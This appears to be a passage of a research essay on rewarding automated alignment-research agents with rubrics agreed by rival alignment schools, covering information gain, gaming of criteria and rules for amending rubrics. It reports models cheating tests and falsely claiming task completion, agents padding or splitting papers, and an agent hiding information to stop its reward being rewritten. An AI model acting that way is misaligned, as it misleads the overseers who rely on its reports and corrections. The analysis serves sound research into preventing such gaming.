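The problem isn't specific to these numbers, because the score rises with the average of the two schools' probabilities, while the information depends on the gap between them. A high average leaves little room for a gap. If a neutral reader is 99% sure that a result will be positive, the experiment can be expected to give at most about 0.01 bits of information about which school is right.

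Dropping the fifth criterion removes the bias against experiment 1 but gives the agent no reason to prefer it. Both experiments now score 1, so any small difference in difficulty decides between them. For instance, rare failures are hard to measure, so experiment 1 might have a 10% chance of missing one of the four method criteria. Its expected score would then fall to 0.975, and the agent would again do better with experiment 2.

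The schools may not notice what they are losing, because confident people expect to learn little from any test. Someone starting from even odds would expect to learn 0.40 bits from experiment 1, while a school already 95% sure of its own view would expect only 0.08 or 0.09. It is therefore better to measure how informative an experiment is from even odds than to ask each school how much it expects to learn.

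### Forms of uninformative work

Nobody has yet used a joint rubric to reward agents, so the evidence about what they would produce comes from other settings, and some of it is only inference.

Li and colleagues' undirected agent built an easy benchmark that everyone would expect to pass, although no rival schools were involved. Human rivals have designed tests with a milder version of this problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment from INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration between supporters of three theories of consciousness. A picture at the edge of a participant's vision seems to vanish because a pattern is rotating around it. Participants either look towards the missing picture or keep their eyes still while the display moves to give them the same view. One theory, which holds that what people see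 changes only when they actively look or attend, predicts with high confidence that the picture will reappear sooner when they move their eyes. The other two theories allow either that result or no difference, with low and medium confidence.

So the result the first theory predicts would not contradict either rival. If a rival split its probability evenly between the two outcomes and the first theory gave 0.9 to an earlier reappearance, the expected information gain would be about 0.15 bits. That is still useful, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They designed each experiment to test one theory more directly than the others, and hope the whole set will distinguish all three.

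Replicating a result on a near-identical system could meet every criterion without informing either school, though this is an inference, not an observed case. Suppose experiment 1 has come out positive. Repeating it on an unrelated model might provide another 0.26 bits of information, if nothing links the two results except which school is right. Repeating it on a lightly retrained copy that is bound to behave the same way would provide none. Both repeats would meet a criterion such as "replicates the finding on a second model", and the copy is cheaper and safer. The nearest evidence is that Chen's agents showed little variety in their methods for sycophancy, but they were trying to beat earlier scores, not replicate a finding.

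An agent could also split one finding among five papers. If each paper meets the criteria and earns its own reward, the agent receives up to five times as much, but the schools learn no more than they would have from a single paper. This too is an inference, and it depends on how the schools assign rewards. If a leaderboard keeps only the best score, an agent has no reason to split its work.

The last form is the hardest to recognise because the schools do make different predictions, but only about a side issue. There is good evidence for this from human collaborations. Robinson and colleagues write that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can push a collaboration towards peripheral tests. Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, finds that the Cogitate test of whether brain areas synchronise had a similar limit, because it left the core of both theories untested.

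Chis-Ciure worries that supporters will treat a success as evidence for the whole theory but blame a failure on the electrodes or the choice of analysis. He proposes that a success should support a claim only if the matching failure would have counted against that same claim, and that both sides should write this down beforehand. His argument is partly that each theory's probabilities for all the possible results add up to one, so if one result favours a theory over its rival, some other result must favour the rival. A school therefore hasn't put its claim at risk unless it can name a result that would favour its rival.

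Expected information gain can hide the same problem, because the total may include information that nobody was arguing about. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the total into two parts:

$$\text{total gain} = \text{gain about which model is right} + \text{gain about the details within each model}$$

If both schools think eight sizes of some effect are equally likely, measuring the effect exactly gains three bits, over seven times as much as experiment 1, but none of that information bears on their dispute. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* simulates an agent that seeks information only about such details and about the current state of its surroundings. After 32 trials it still could not separate two plausible hypotheses, whereas an agent that also sought information about which model was right did better on the same cues.

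### Errors that reviewers miss and evidence that they count twice

The papers discussed so far have all been correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated alignment research to also contain errors, clustered where reviewers are least likely to catch them. More training could make those errors even harder to spot. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Because agents write so much, reviewers will have less time for each paper.

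This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues do cite bad behaviour in models from the spring of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These cases show that the models have the tendency, but evaluators caught them, so we still don't know how many errors went undetected.

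Rival reviewers should help, since each school knows where the other tends to be careless. To see how much, suppose there are 300 errors, 100 of each of three types, and the two schools catch errors independently. Behavioural reviewers catch 90% of the first type and 10% of the second, mathematical reviewers do the reverse, and each school catches 10% of the third.

| Type of error | Left after behavioural review | Left after review by both schools |
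|---|---|---|
| Behavioural reviewers usually catch it | 10 | 9 |
| Mathematical reviewers usually catch it | 90 | 9 |
| Both schools usually miss it | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 190 | 99 |

Adding the second school nearly halves the number of surviving errors, which is a large benefit. But errors that both schools usually miss now make up 82% of the survivors, up from 47%, and training an agent on the joint verdict would raise that share further. Bowkis and colleagues' argument therefore still applies to rival reviewers, although two schools together have a smaller blind spot than one. How much smaller depends on how many assumptions the schools share, and nobody seems to have measured that.

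Their second argument is that individually sound results can be combined wrongly. They imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rely on the same questionable theory of how models behave, a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

Treating results that share a method as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. A positive result in experiment 1 multiplies the odds for the behavioural view by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), so ten independent positive results would turn even odds into about 3.4 million to one. But if there is a 10% chance that the method used in all ten papers gives a positive result whatever the truth is, ten positive results would justify odds of only about 4 to 1. No number of further papers using that method could raise the odds above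 10 to 1.

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such hidden links. Agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Using reviewers from rival schools reduces the shared biases and probably the shared methods and assumptions, since a mathematical researcher will readily point out what ten behavioural papers have in common. It does nothing about the shared weights and training data, because if one model wrote all the papers, both schools are still reviewing the work of a single author.

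One remedy they suggest is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new outputs, then score those outputs by how well a second agent can use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. This would remove most of the incentive to split a finding into many papers. But it would not test whether the original conclusions were true, and many unsurprising results would be easy to condense.

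Uninformative work is harder for reviewers to deal with than error, because the paper really does meet the criteria and there is no mistake to catch. The rival schools have the knowledge to identify such a paper, since each could have said in advance what result it expected. But a rubric that covers only the finished paper doesn't use those expectations.

### Putting a value on disagreement

In *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023) argue that adversarial collaborations have focused too much on falsifying theories, since most experiments are informative without being decisive. In their method, each side turns its theory into a model that assigns probabilities to the possible results. The collaborators use these models to help choose experiments, then compare how well each model predicted the data and carry the updated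 odds into the next study.

In experiment 1, a positive result would multiply the odds for the behavioural view by 4.5, and a negative one would multiply the odds against it by 8. Neither result would end the dispute, but two independent positive results would bring the odds to about 20 to 1, and both schools could see how the odds had changed.

INTREPID has adopted part of this approach. Its theorists registered a level of confidence with each prediction, and those levels affect how much a result counts for or against their theory. Robinson and colleagues say they may do a full Bayesian analysis across all the experiments. They were still collecting data for the eye-movement experiment when they published its protocol in December 2025, so the method hasn't yet been used through a complete dispute.

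Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, built a version in which language models play the rivals. They chose three theories of how people sort things into categories: by comparing them with remembered examples (GCM), by following a simple rule with exceptions (RULEX), or by forming clusters as needed (SUSTAIN). Each round ran as follows:

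1. A program-writing system turned each theory into one or more working models. (It did this before the first round, and the agents could adjust the models later.)
2. The system worked out where the models' predictions differed most.
3. Each agent proposed experiments that would separate its theory from the others.
4. The system ran whichever valid proposal had the highest expected information gain and updated its belief in each theory.
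5. The agents interpreted the result, criticised their rivals and revised their own models.

The researchers knew the right answer because a computer program based on one of the theories produced all the data, with random answers mixed in at rates from 0 to 40%.

With no random answers, the system always identified the right theory. It still identified GCM at every noise level and SUSTAIN at all but the highest. Once more than 10% of answers were random, however, it could no longer recover RULEX and began to favour a wrong theory. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the program-writing system was better at producing models of the other two kinds. This matters for alignment schools because a claim about failures too rare to sample is harder to turn into a simulation than a claim about average behaviour. The mathematical school might fare worse because a language model had expressed its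 theory badly.

That study used expected information gain only to select the next experiment, and nobody trained an agent to raise it. The simplest way to use it as a reward is to multiply it by an experiment's score on the method criteria. Experiment 1 would then earn about 60 times the reward of experiment 2.

This has one advantage over the criterion that asked for a positive result, because the schools can calculate the expected gain before the agent runs anything, so the agent can't increase that part of its reward by manipulating the data. They could also discourage splitting and copying by calculating each paper's gain given the papers before it. Rainforth and colleagues note that gains calculated this way add up to the gain of the whole series, so splitting a finding into five papers would earn no more than reporting it in one.

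### Gaming the new score

The schools have to supply the probabilities, and they care what the agents study. Suppose the mathematical school fears experiment 1 and reports a probability of 0.6 for a positive result when it believes 0.2. The apparent gain falls from 0.40 bits to 0.09, and the agent chooses a different experiment. A school could also attract agents to a favourite topic by inventing a disagreement. If the mathematical school reported 0.3 for experiment 2 instead of the 0.90 it believes, the apparent gain would rise from 0.007 bits to 0.37.

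The usual protection is a proper scoring rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls a rule proper if experts who want the best expected score should report what they truly believe. One example is the quadratic score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For a school that believes $q$ and reports $r$, the expected penalty is

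$$q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when the report is honest. If the mathematical school reports 0.6 when it believes 0.2, its expected penalty doubles from 0.16 to 0.32. If it invents a disagreement about experiment 2, its expected penalty there rises fivefold, from 0.09 to 0.45.

Scoring the schools' forecasts works quite well against invented disagreements, because these lead the agent to run the experiment and expose the false forecast. It works much less well against hidden disagreements. If the mathematical school says 0.6, experiment 1 looks uninformative, so the agent never runs it and there is no outcome to score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the general problem that when a decision-maker always takes the option the forecasts favour, there may be no scoring rule that makes honesty the best strategy.

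One solution is to choose experiments partly at random, giving every proposal at least a 5% chance of going ahead. If the penalty were 20 times as large for an experiment that went ahead at 5% odds, the school's expected penalty would be the same as if the experiment were certain to run. However, agents would spend some of their time on experiments that look worthless. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this waste by scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences, but for alignment that would mean trusting another proxy.

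Even a well-designed penalty may be too small. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of an expert who misreports demand for a product so that the company will favour her own division, and develops scoring rules to offset such interests. A school whose funding or reputation depends on the agents' choices has a similar incentive to misreport. To set a large enough penalty, the organisers would need to know roughly how much the school stands to gain, and the school has no reason to tell them.

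The schools could also collude. If they honestly report 0.9 and 0.2 for experiment 1, their penalties add up to 0.65 after a positive result and 0.85 after a negative one. If both report 0.55, the totals fall to 0.405 and 0.605. Their combined penalty is 0.245 lower either way, and the experiment appears to have no information value. Rivals might find it hard to agree on how to share this gain. Scoring each school on the difference between its penalty and its rival's would remove the incentive to collude, because the two scores would always add up to zero.

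Scoring rules don't stop the agent itself from gaming the measure by looking for trivial disagreements. Two schools that have never thought about whether a certain small model lies more often in French than in English might sincerely give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Treating those forecasts as if they followed from each school's theory would give the experiment 0.40 bits, the same as experiment 1. An agent that could search thousands of such questions would find plenty of similar disagreements, and most would take less work than looking for rare failures. The calculation requires researchers to specify which question the information is about, and as Rainforth and colleagues point out, they can define the gain for almost any quantity. The schools could require each forecast to come with an explanation of how it follows from a central claim, as Chis-Ciure recommends. But then a judge has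 to assess the explanation, and an agent can learn to write explanations that the judge accepts.

Honest schools with a relevant question can still be wrong about what an experiment will measure. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that when the assumed statistical model is wrong, expected information gain can favour designs that only look informative. Suppose neither school has considered that the AI in experiment 1 might recognise the test and behave well because of it. If there is an even chance of this, and recognition guarantees a positive result, the true probabilities of a positive result are 0.95 and 0.6, and the expected gain is 0.14 bits instead of the calculated 0.40. An agent rewarded for the calculated gain would tend to find the experiments where the schools' assumptions are most mistaken, much as the agents in earlier sections found their judges' weak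 points.

A scoring rule also needs an outcome, and the outcomes that matter most to these schools may be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that months of structured discussion in that project produced little convergence. A scoring rule could show within a few weeks which school was better at predicting experiment 1. But the schools are divided over whether that experiment is good evidence about far more capable systems, and no forecast about that can be scored in time to reward the agent.

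## Who may change the criteria once gaming is found, and how?

Agents that find an easy way to game one of the agreed criteria will keep doing so unless the schools change the criterion. But the schools would then be rewriting it knowing which papers it has helped, which precommitment was supposed to prevent.

Whoever acts last can exploit the rubric. If the rubric is fixed, the agent acts last and can study the criteria to find the easiest way to meet them. If the schools can amend the rubric, they act last, and each can look at the results before proposing wording that suits it. A good amendment rule would let the schools respond to what the agents are doing but not to which school is winning.

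### The case for fixing the criteria

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best to announce but no longer best to carry out once other people have acted on it. For example, the promise of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. If a government broke its promise whenever doing so looked best, people would soon invent less. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes the general argument for binding rules, and the Nobel committee's account of their 2004 prize applies it to tax rates and monetary policy.

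The problem can arise even when nobody is selfish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society whose households all have the same tastes, so two schools that agreed about everything could still face it. Suppose they want agents to attempt risky experiments, which succeed one time in ten. Their rubric gives 1 for a success and 0.6 for a well-run failure, while a safe experiment earns 0.5. A risky experiment is then worth 0.64 on average, so the agent has a reason to try it. But a failed experiment may not teach the schools much, and after reading the paper they might both think 0.2 a fairer score. If they mark every failure down to 0.2, a risky experiment is worth only 0.28 on average, and the agent goes back to safe ones.

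Kydland and Prescott were writing about people, who can anticipate a broken promise. An agent in training doesn't need to anticipate anything, because it learns from the scores it receives. But the schools do look ahead, and neither has much reason to trade concessions over how the criteria are weighted if its rival can reopen the question after the first batch of papers.

Scientists have a similar practice called preregistration, in which they record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. The psychologist Daniël Lakens justifies it by the severity of the test. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can get almost any claim to pass, so passing is weak evidence for the claim. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) endorses this reasoning. Rubin (2025)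 disputes it, and also notes that an older justification relies on a distinction between "confirmatory" and "exploratory" analyses that has no agreed formal definition.

Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, write that researchers who follow their plans perfectly are the exception, and that most departures in psychology go unreported or are reported unsystematically. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* found mismatches mainly in how researchers collected data, which statistical models they used and what they excluded. The schools should expect similar departures from their criteria. Even if they never rewrite a criterion, someone will have to tell the judge how to handle an awkward case. That instruction can change the criterion as much as a rewrite would, so banning amendments might just make the changes harder to see.

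### The case for allowing changes

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's reward to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose possible outputs are too numerous for anyone to assign a reward to each in advance.

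People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. The criterion "repeats the finding on a second model" has a similar gap. Most researchers would understand that a near-identical copy of the first model doesn't count, but an agent rewarded for satisfying the wording has no incentive to avoid using one.

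Leaving a contract incomplete can also be sensible. If the parties expect to know more later, they can plan to renegotiate or let a third party fill the gaps. They still have to settle who decides what the contract doesn't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that economists including Oliver Hart and John Moore concluded that this authority should go to whoever's decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result.

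Lakens doesn't think researchers should always stick to their plans either. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), he argues that a departure can make a test more severe as well as less. He discusses five situations that may require one: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the failure of a secondary hypothesis that the test relied on.

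The replication criterion fits the fourth situation, since the schools had assumed that a second model would be an independent check. A close copy will almost certainly repeat any quirk of the first model, while a separately trained model might do so only 20% of the time. Requiring a separately trained model therefore makes the test more severe. Greater severity is a useful standard for an amendment because it doesn't depend on which school the results favour, though somebody still has to apply it.

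### How training systems already rewrite their rubrics

Several teams have built systems that change a rubric while a model is training on it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started from criteria that people had written for each prompt. Their method, OnlineRubrics, repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of the model writes several more.
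2. A second model compares the answers in eight pairs. It turns any important difference that the rubric doesn't cover into a new weighted criterion.
3. The system removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the training algorithm updates the model.

The trained model also scored higher on new prompts when the researchers marked its answers with the human-written criteria alone (63.2, against 61.0 for a model trained without the added criteria). So the added criteria seem to have helped the model meet the original standard rather than just replacing it.

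In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for sources and write long answers with citations. Before training, a rubric-writing model searches for material on each question and drafts criteria that stay in place throughout. During training, it reads the new answers and adds criteria that reward strengths or penalise tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The system then drops any added criterion that gives every answer the same score and, of the rest, keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

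Applying that pruning rule to the agreed criteria would be dangerous for a joint rubric. If no paper yet estimates the rate of very rare failures, a criterion that requires this estimate would give every paper the same score. The system would then delete the criterion, even though the mathematical school may consider it the most important one.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a memory of earlier rubric changes. One model examines each answer for signs of gaming and for flaws in the rubric. Others summarise the batch and search the records of earlier steps. An updating model then closes a loophole, raises the standard or leaves the rubric mostly alone, and records what it did and why. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a model trained on the starting rubric scored 38.9%. Updating the rubric without the memory raised this only to 39.1%, while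 updating with it raised the score to 41.2%. The memory was also useful because some tricks came back. Keyword stuffing became less common until the middle of training, then increased slightly.

*MetaRubric* comes closest to a formal amendment procedure. The rubric can change only between stages of training. Criteria that the model often fails gain weight, within limits, and a proposer can suggest one clearer wording. A reference panel has already judged 20 held-out cases by the original criteria, without seeing the proposal. The new wording must raise agreement with the panel by more than 0.02, and a separate review must confirm that it keeps the original meaning.

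| Method | Who writes the changes | What stays fixed | Benefit of updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | The human-written criteria | Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, up from 46.4% to 55.0% |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | The criteria drafted before training | Up to 2 points, averaged over several benchmarks |
| AMARIS | GPT-5.1 | Nothing | 2.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, 1.8 on HealthBench |
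| MetaRubric | GPT-5.4-mini, in its HealthBench configuration | The meaning of the original criteria | 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard, 4.4 on questions about dental X-rays |

The gains are mostly modest but they point the same way, so there is a real cost to never changing a rubric. (MetaRubric's full advantage over ordinary training is as high as 20.4 points on one medical benchmark, but that figure includes better checking of evidence as well as updating.)

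In all four systems, a model chosen by one development team writes the changes, and no rival can object. That is reasonable when everyone wants the same thing and an outside benchmark can confirm the improvement, but rival alignment schools have neither a shared goal nor such a benchmark. MetaRubric's safeguards are also less independent than they look, because in its HealthBench configuration GPT-5.4-mini proposes the wording, reviews it, is part of the reference panel and judges the answers during training.

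Even a routine update could undo the balance of weights that the rival schools agreed on. In the invented rubric from the first section, the mathematical school's own criteria hold 44% of the weight, and agents would probably fail them most often. MetaRubric's HealthBench settings let a weight rise by 20% or fall by a sixth, so its updates could raise that share to 53% without anyone voting for it.

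### A dispute over replication

In an invented case, the joint rubric gives credit to any paper that repeats its main finding on a second model. The first 40 papers all earn the credit. Thirty of them support the behavioural school's view that honesty training on ordinary conversations also prevents rare failures, and ten support the mathematical school's doubts. Someone then checks the models and finds that in 26 of the papers the "second model" is a lightly retrained copy of the first, and that 24 of those 26 support the behavioural school.

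The obvious fix is to require a second, separately pretrained model, but each school prefers a different wording. The mathematical school proposes the rigorous-sounding requirement that the second model also be ten times as large. This would mostly hurt the behavioural school, because showing that failures have become rarer takes a large test on every model, while a few confirmed failures may be enough to show that they haven't gone away. The behavioural school proposes that a copy of the first model should count if it has had at least a day of further training.

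| What counts as a second model | Behavioural papers credited | Mathematical papers credited | Agreement with a neutral reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any second model (the current wording) | 30 | 10 | 35% |
| One pretrained separately | 6 | 8 | 100% |
| One pretrained separately and ten times as large | 1 | 7 | 85% |
| One pretrained separately, or a copy with a day's further training | 22 | 8 | 60% |

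The last column assumes a neutral reader who accepts all 14 separately pretrained models and rejects all 26 copies. Real readers would not separate the two groups so cleanly. The outcome depends heavily on who gets to choose.

| Rule | Who can block the needed fix | Who can force a self-serving wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Either school | Neither school alone |
| Majority vote of three schools | Any two schools | Any two schools |
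| Neutral arbiter | The arbiter | The arbiter, perhaps misled by a school |
| Panel that can't see the papers' conclusions | A majority of the panel | A majority of the panel, probably without realising it |

#### Unanimity

The behavioural school has the most to lose from the fix. If every school must agree to a change, it can block the new wording and ask for something in return for its agreement, such as a lower weight on rare failures. Economists call this hold-up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one.

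The schools could weaken this veto by agreeing that agents earn nothing for meeting a disputed criterion until the dispute is settled. The behavioural school would then gain much less by refusing. But either school could suspend any criterion it disliked by disputing it, and while the replication criterion was suspended, agents would have no reason to replicate anything.

#### Majority vote

With only two schools, a majority vote is the same as unanimity, so majority voting makes a difference only if a third school joins. Interpretability researchers might have no stake in this dispute and vote on its merits, but they might also trade their vote for a heavier weight on explaining mechanisms.

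Giving each researcher a vote would be worse than voting by school, because the behavioural school is so large that it could often outvote everyone else. It could reject the fix and adopt its own wording on the same day. Voting by school seems reasonably safe if there are several schools and most have nothing to gain from the amendment, but nobody can guarantee that beforehand.

#### A neutral arbiter

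Kahneman and Hertwig used an arbiter, and an arbiter here could adopt the second wording in the table. But finding one would be difficult, because someone who knows enough to judge whether two models are too similar will often belong to one of the schools or hope to work with one.

Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, would limit the arbiter's power. Each school submits one wording, and the arbiter must pick one unchanged. If the mathematical school insists on a model ten times as large, it risks losing to a more moderate proposal from its rival, so both schools have a reason to submit something close to the obvious fix. This works less well if everyone knows which school the arbiter favors.

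#### A panel that can't see the conclusions

The panel reads each paper with the results removed and decides whether the second model is a fair test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an economic model in which a principal who stays uninformed can credibly promise not to interfere. A panel that doesn't know which school a paper supports makes the same kind of promise.

Hiding the papers' conclusions from the panel is a weak safeguard here. Of the 26 papers that used a copy, 24 support the behavioural school, so a panel member who had heard about the pattern could guess such a paper's conclusion with 92% accuracy. It would be better to show the panel pairs of models without the papers and ask only whether the two models in each pair are different enough.

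Hiding the conclusions from the panel also hides some of the harm. To the panel, the demand for a much larger model looks like a higher standard, and it can't see that only one behavioural paper would survive. But it still sees that six papers it considered sound would lose their credit, and this helps in comparing the proposed wordings with each other. A rule like MetaRubric's, which accepts a wording if it improves agreement with the panel by some minimum amount, would accept every proposal in the table, because they all improve on 35%. Choosing the wording with the highest agreement would select the fix that the schools need.

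Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to compare three whole rubrics without telling it which was which: the starting rubric, one updated without memory, and the final one from AMARIS. It chose the AMARIS rubric 68% of the time and the starting rubric 8%. One model's preferences are limited evidence, but a comparison like this is easy to run.

The panel seems the best of the four rules for this dispute, provided it compares rival wordings directly. It would be much less useful for a criterion such as "States a result that would matter without these particular models", since nobody can judge the importance of a result they aren't allowed to see.

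### Thresholds, review dates and old scores

The schools can decide in advance how much gaming is enough to reopen a criterion. For example, the panel could check 20 randomly chosen papers that earned credit under the criterion, which would be reopened for repair if at least six didn't deserve the credit.

| Share of credits that are undeserved | Chance of reopening, 20 papers and a threshold of 6 | Chance of reopening, 100 papers and a threshold of 20 |
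|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 58% | 99% |
| 65%, as in the dispute | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The small sample is enough to catch blatant gaming, but it will often miss a problem that affects three papers in ten. MetaRubric's test of a new wording also uses 20 cases. If each case provides one yes-or-no verdict, a single changed verdict moves agreement by 0.05, more than the required 0.02. A negotiated rubric would need a stricter test, because each side would look for a wording that passes by luck.

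Fixed review dates stop a school from demanding a review the week after a bad result. They also give agents time to exploit a flaw, but the AMARIS experiments suggest that short delays do little harm. When Wu and colleagues varied the gap between updates from one training step to eight, scores on six of the seven benchmarks differed by no more than 0.7 points. But even the longest gap allowed about 50 updates in a 400-step run, and a committee could not meet nearly that often.

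Reviews should probably happen after a set number of papers rather than on fixed dates. At the pace of the agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, one team could produce more than 6,000 methods between quarterly meetings.

Each version of the rubric also needs a number. *Update your preregistration* describes how PsychArchives, a repository for psychology research, handles versions. Researchers who change a plan before they have access to the data get a new version with its own timestamp and permanent identifier, and the old version remains on record. They report later changes separately, as deviations. If every score carried a version number, readers could tell when someone was comparing a 0.8 under the old replication criterion with a 0.8 under the new one.

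Whether to rescore old papers depends on what the scores are for. On a leaderboard, rescoring is necessary because otherwise the papers that used copies will stay near the top, and agents will keep learning from them. If the scores were used to train an agent, rescoring its old papers isn't enough, because that doesn't remove the habits the old scores reinforced. The developers would have to go back to an earlier version of the agent and retrain it under the new rubric.

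Evidence is mixed on how well criteria revised during one run work when frozen for the next. Wu and colleagues froze the final AMARIS rubric and used it from the start of a new run, which recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain from updating, depending on the benchmark. *MetaRubric* reports a similar test that recovered only 5.0% of its method's gain over the untrained model on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on the dental questions. It suggests that criteria emphasised late in training may suit the mistakes a model makes at that stage. The two studies measured the gain from different starting points, and the *MetaRubric* result comes from one run per benchmark, so neither is a safe guide to what would happen with research agents.

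Rescoring also tempts the schools most, because in the invented dispute it turns a 30–10 lead into a 6–8 deficit. Publishing both scores for every old paper would make the argument somewhat less heated, since readers could see both what the agent was rewarded for at the time and how the paper scores now. No one has to accept a copy as a real replication just because it earned credit under version 1.

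### Fixing the procedure instead of the criteria

The schools could set the rules for amending the rubric in their original agreement and leave the criteria themselves open to change. For example, after every 500 papers a panel would audit 100 of the credits awarded under each criterion. If it rejected at least 20 under any criterion, each school would submit one new wording for it, and the panel would adopt the one that best matched its own verdicts on held-out papers.

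This procedure deals with much of the original conflict, because neither school could start or stop an amendment alone, and neither would know when signing the agreement which future disputes it would want to win. The schools should therefore find it easier to accept a fair procedure than a fair answer to a dispute already under way. Their ignorance is only partial, however, because the behavioural school can already guess that it will supply most of the papers, and it will negotiate with that in mind.

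The procedure is an incomplete contract too. It doesn't specify who replaces a panel member who resigns, or whether a new wording can split one criterion into two. Schools that lose an argument over a criterion may then dispute the procedure, much as each side in the Cogitate study criticized the tests its own theory had failed. These disputes should at least be rarer than disputes over criteria, because one procedure covers many criteria.

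#### How agents could game it

If the panel closes only the tricks that account for at least a fifth of a criterion's credits, less common tricks will tend to survive, even if no agent plans it that way. Suppose 10% of the credits under each of seven criteria are undeserved. No criterion is likely to reach the one-fifth threshold, but if the undeserved credits are spread independently, 52% of papers credited on all seven criteria would have at least one. The schools could add a second threshold for the rubric as a whole.

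Agents could also make gaming harder to find. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an advanced system that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to prevent the change. An agent could omit from its paper that the second model is a retrained copy, so the panel would need access to the models as well as the text. OnlineRubrics compares an agent's work with that of its earlier version, but this comparison won't reveal a fault that both versions share. Because Wen's agents kept finding new shortcuts after researchers had blocked the old ones, the schools should expect to use the procedure regularly.

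#### How schools could game it

A school that runs its own agents could have them exploit a criterion its rival values, to push that criterion over the threshold. The best protection is probably to let the procedure repair criteria but never delete them or change their weights, so that this tactic would only lead to the rival's criterion being improved.

Hart and Moore's reasoning might favour letting the school that originally asked for the criterion draft the repair, since it knows best what the criterion was for and has most reason to put work into getting it right. But if the mathematical school had asked for the replication criterion, it could have drafted the version that demanded a much larger model. It seems safer to let both schools submit a wording and to compare the two wordings against the panel's verdicts.

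Schools could also keep proposing amendments until one succeeds by chance. MetaRubric allows only one proposed revision between stages. The schools could adopt a similar limit for each review, and use new held-out papers each time so that nobody can tailor an amendment's wording to the old ones.

The procedure can't stop a school from leaving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human contracts work because courts enforce them and people who break them lose money or reputation. Alignment schools have no court, and a school that has lost three amendments in a row may decide that staying would hurt its reputation more than leaving. The agreement should therefore specify what happens to the agents if a school withdraws. One option is to stop rewarding them under the joint rubric until the schools have negotiated a new one. That would make leaving harmful to both schools, but it would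 also let either one shut the project down. Another option is to keep using the last version both schools accepted, although the agents may already be able to game it by then.

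## Can gaming be reduced without changing the agreed criteria?

Every amendment to the rubric gives the schools a chance to reopen old arguments, so they have good reason to look for ways to reduce gaming without changing it. An agent can earn an undeserved score because the judge credits something that isn't in the paper, because the rubric lacks a criterion it needs, or because the paper is sound but contains nothing new to either school. Most safeguards address only one or two of these problems.

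### Scoring a random part of the rubric

When a rubric is fixed, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every step of training. *Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, describes a way to make that reward less reliable without changing the rubric's wording. At each step, the training system leaves a new random selection of the criteria out of the reward, usually 30% or 50% of them, but always keeps at least three. It marks every answer to a given prompt on the same criteria so that the scores are comparable.

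The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, using a weaker judge's scores as the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also scored the models' answers to questions outside the training data. In the medical runs without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score for the same answers kept rising.

| Largest model, stronger judge's score | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
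|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
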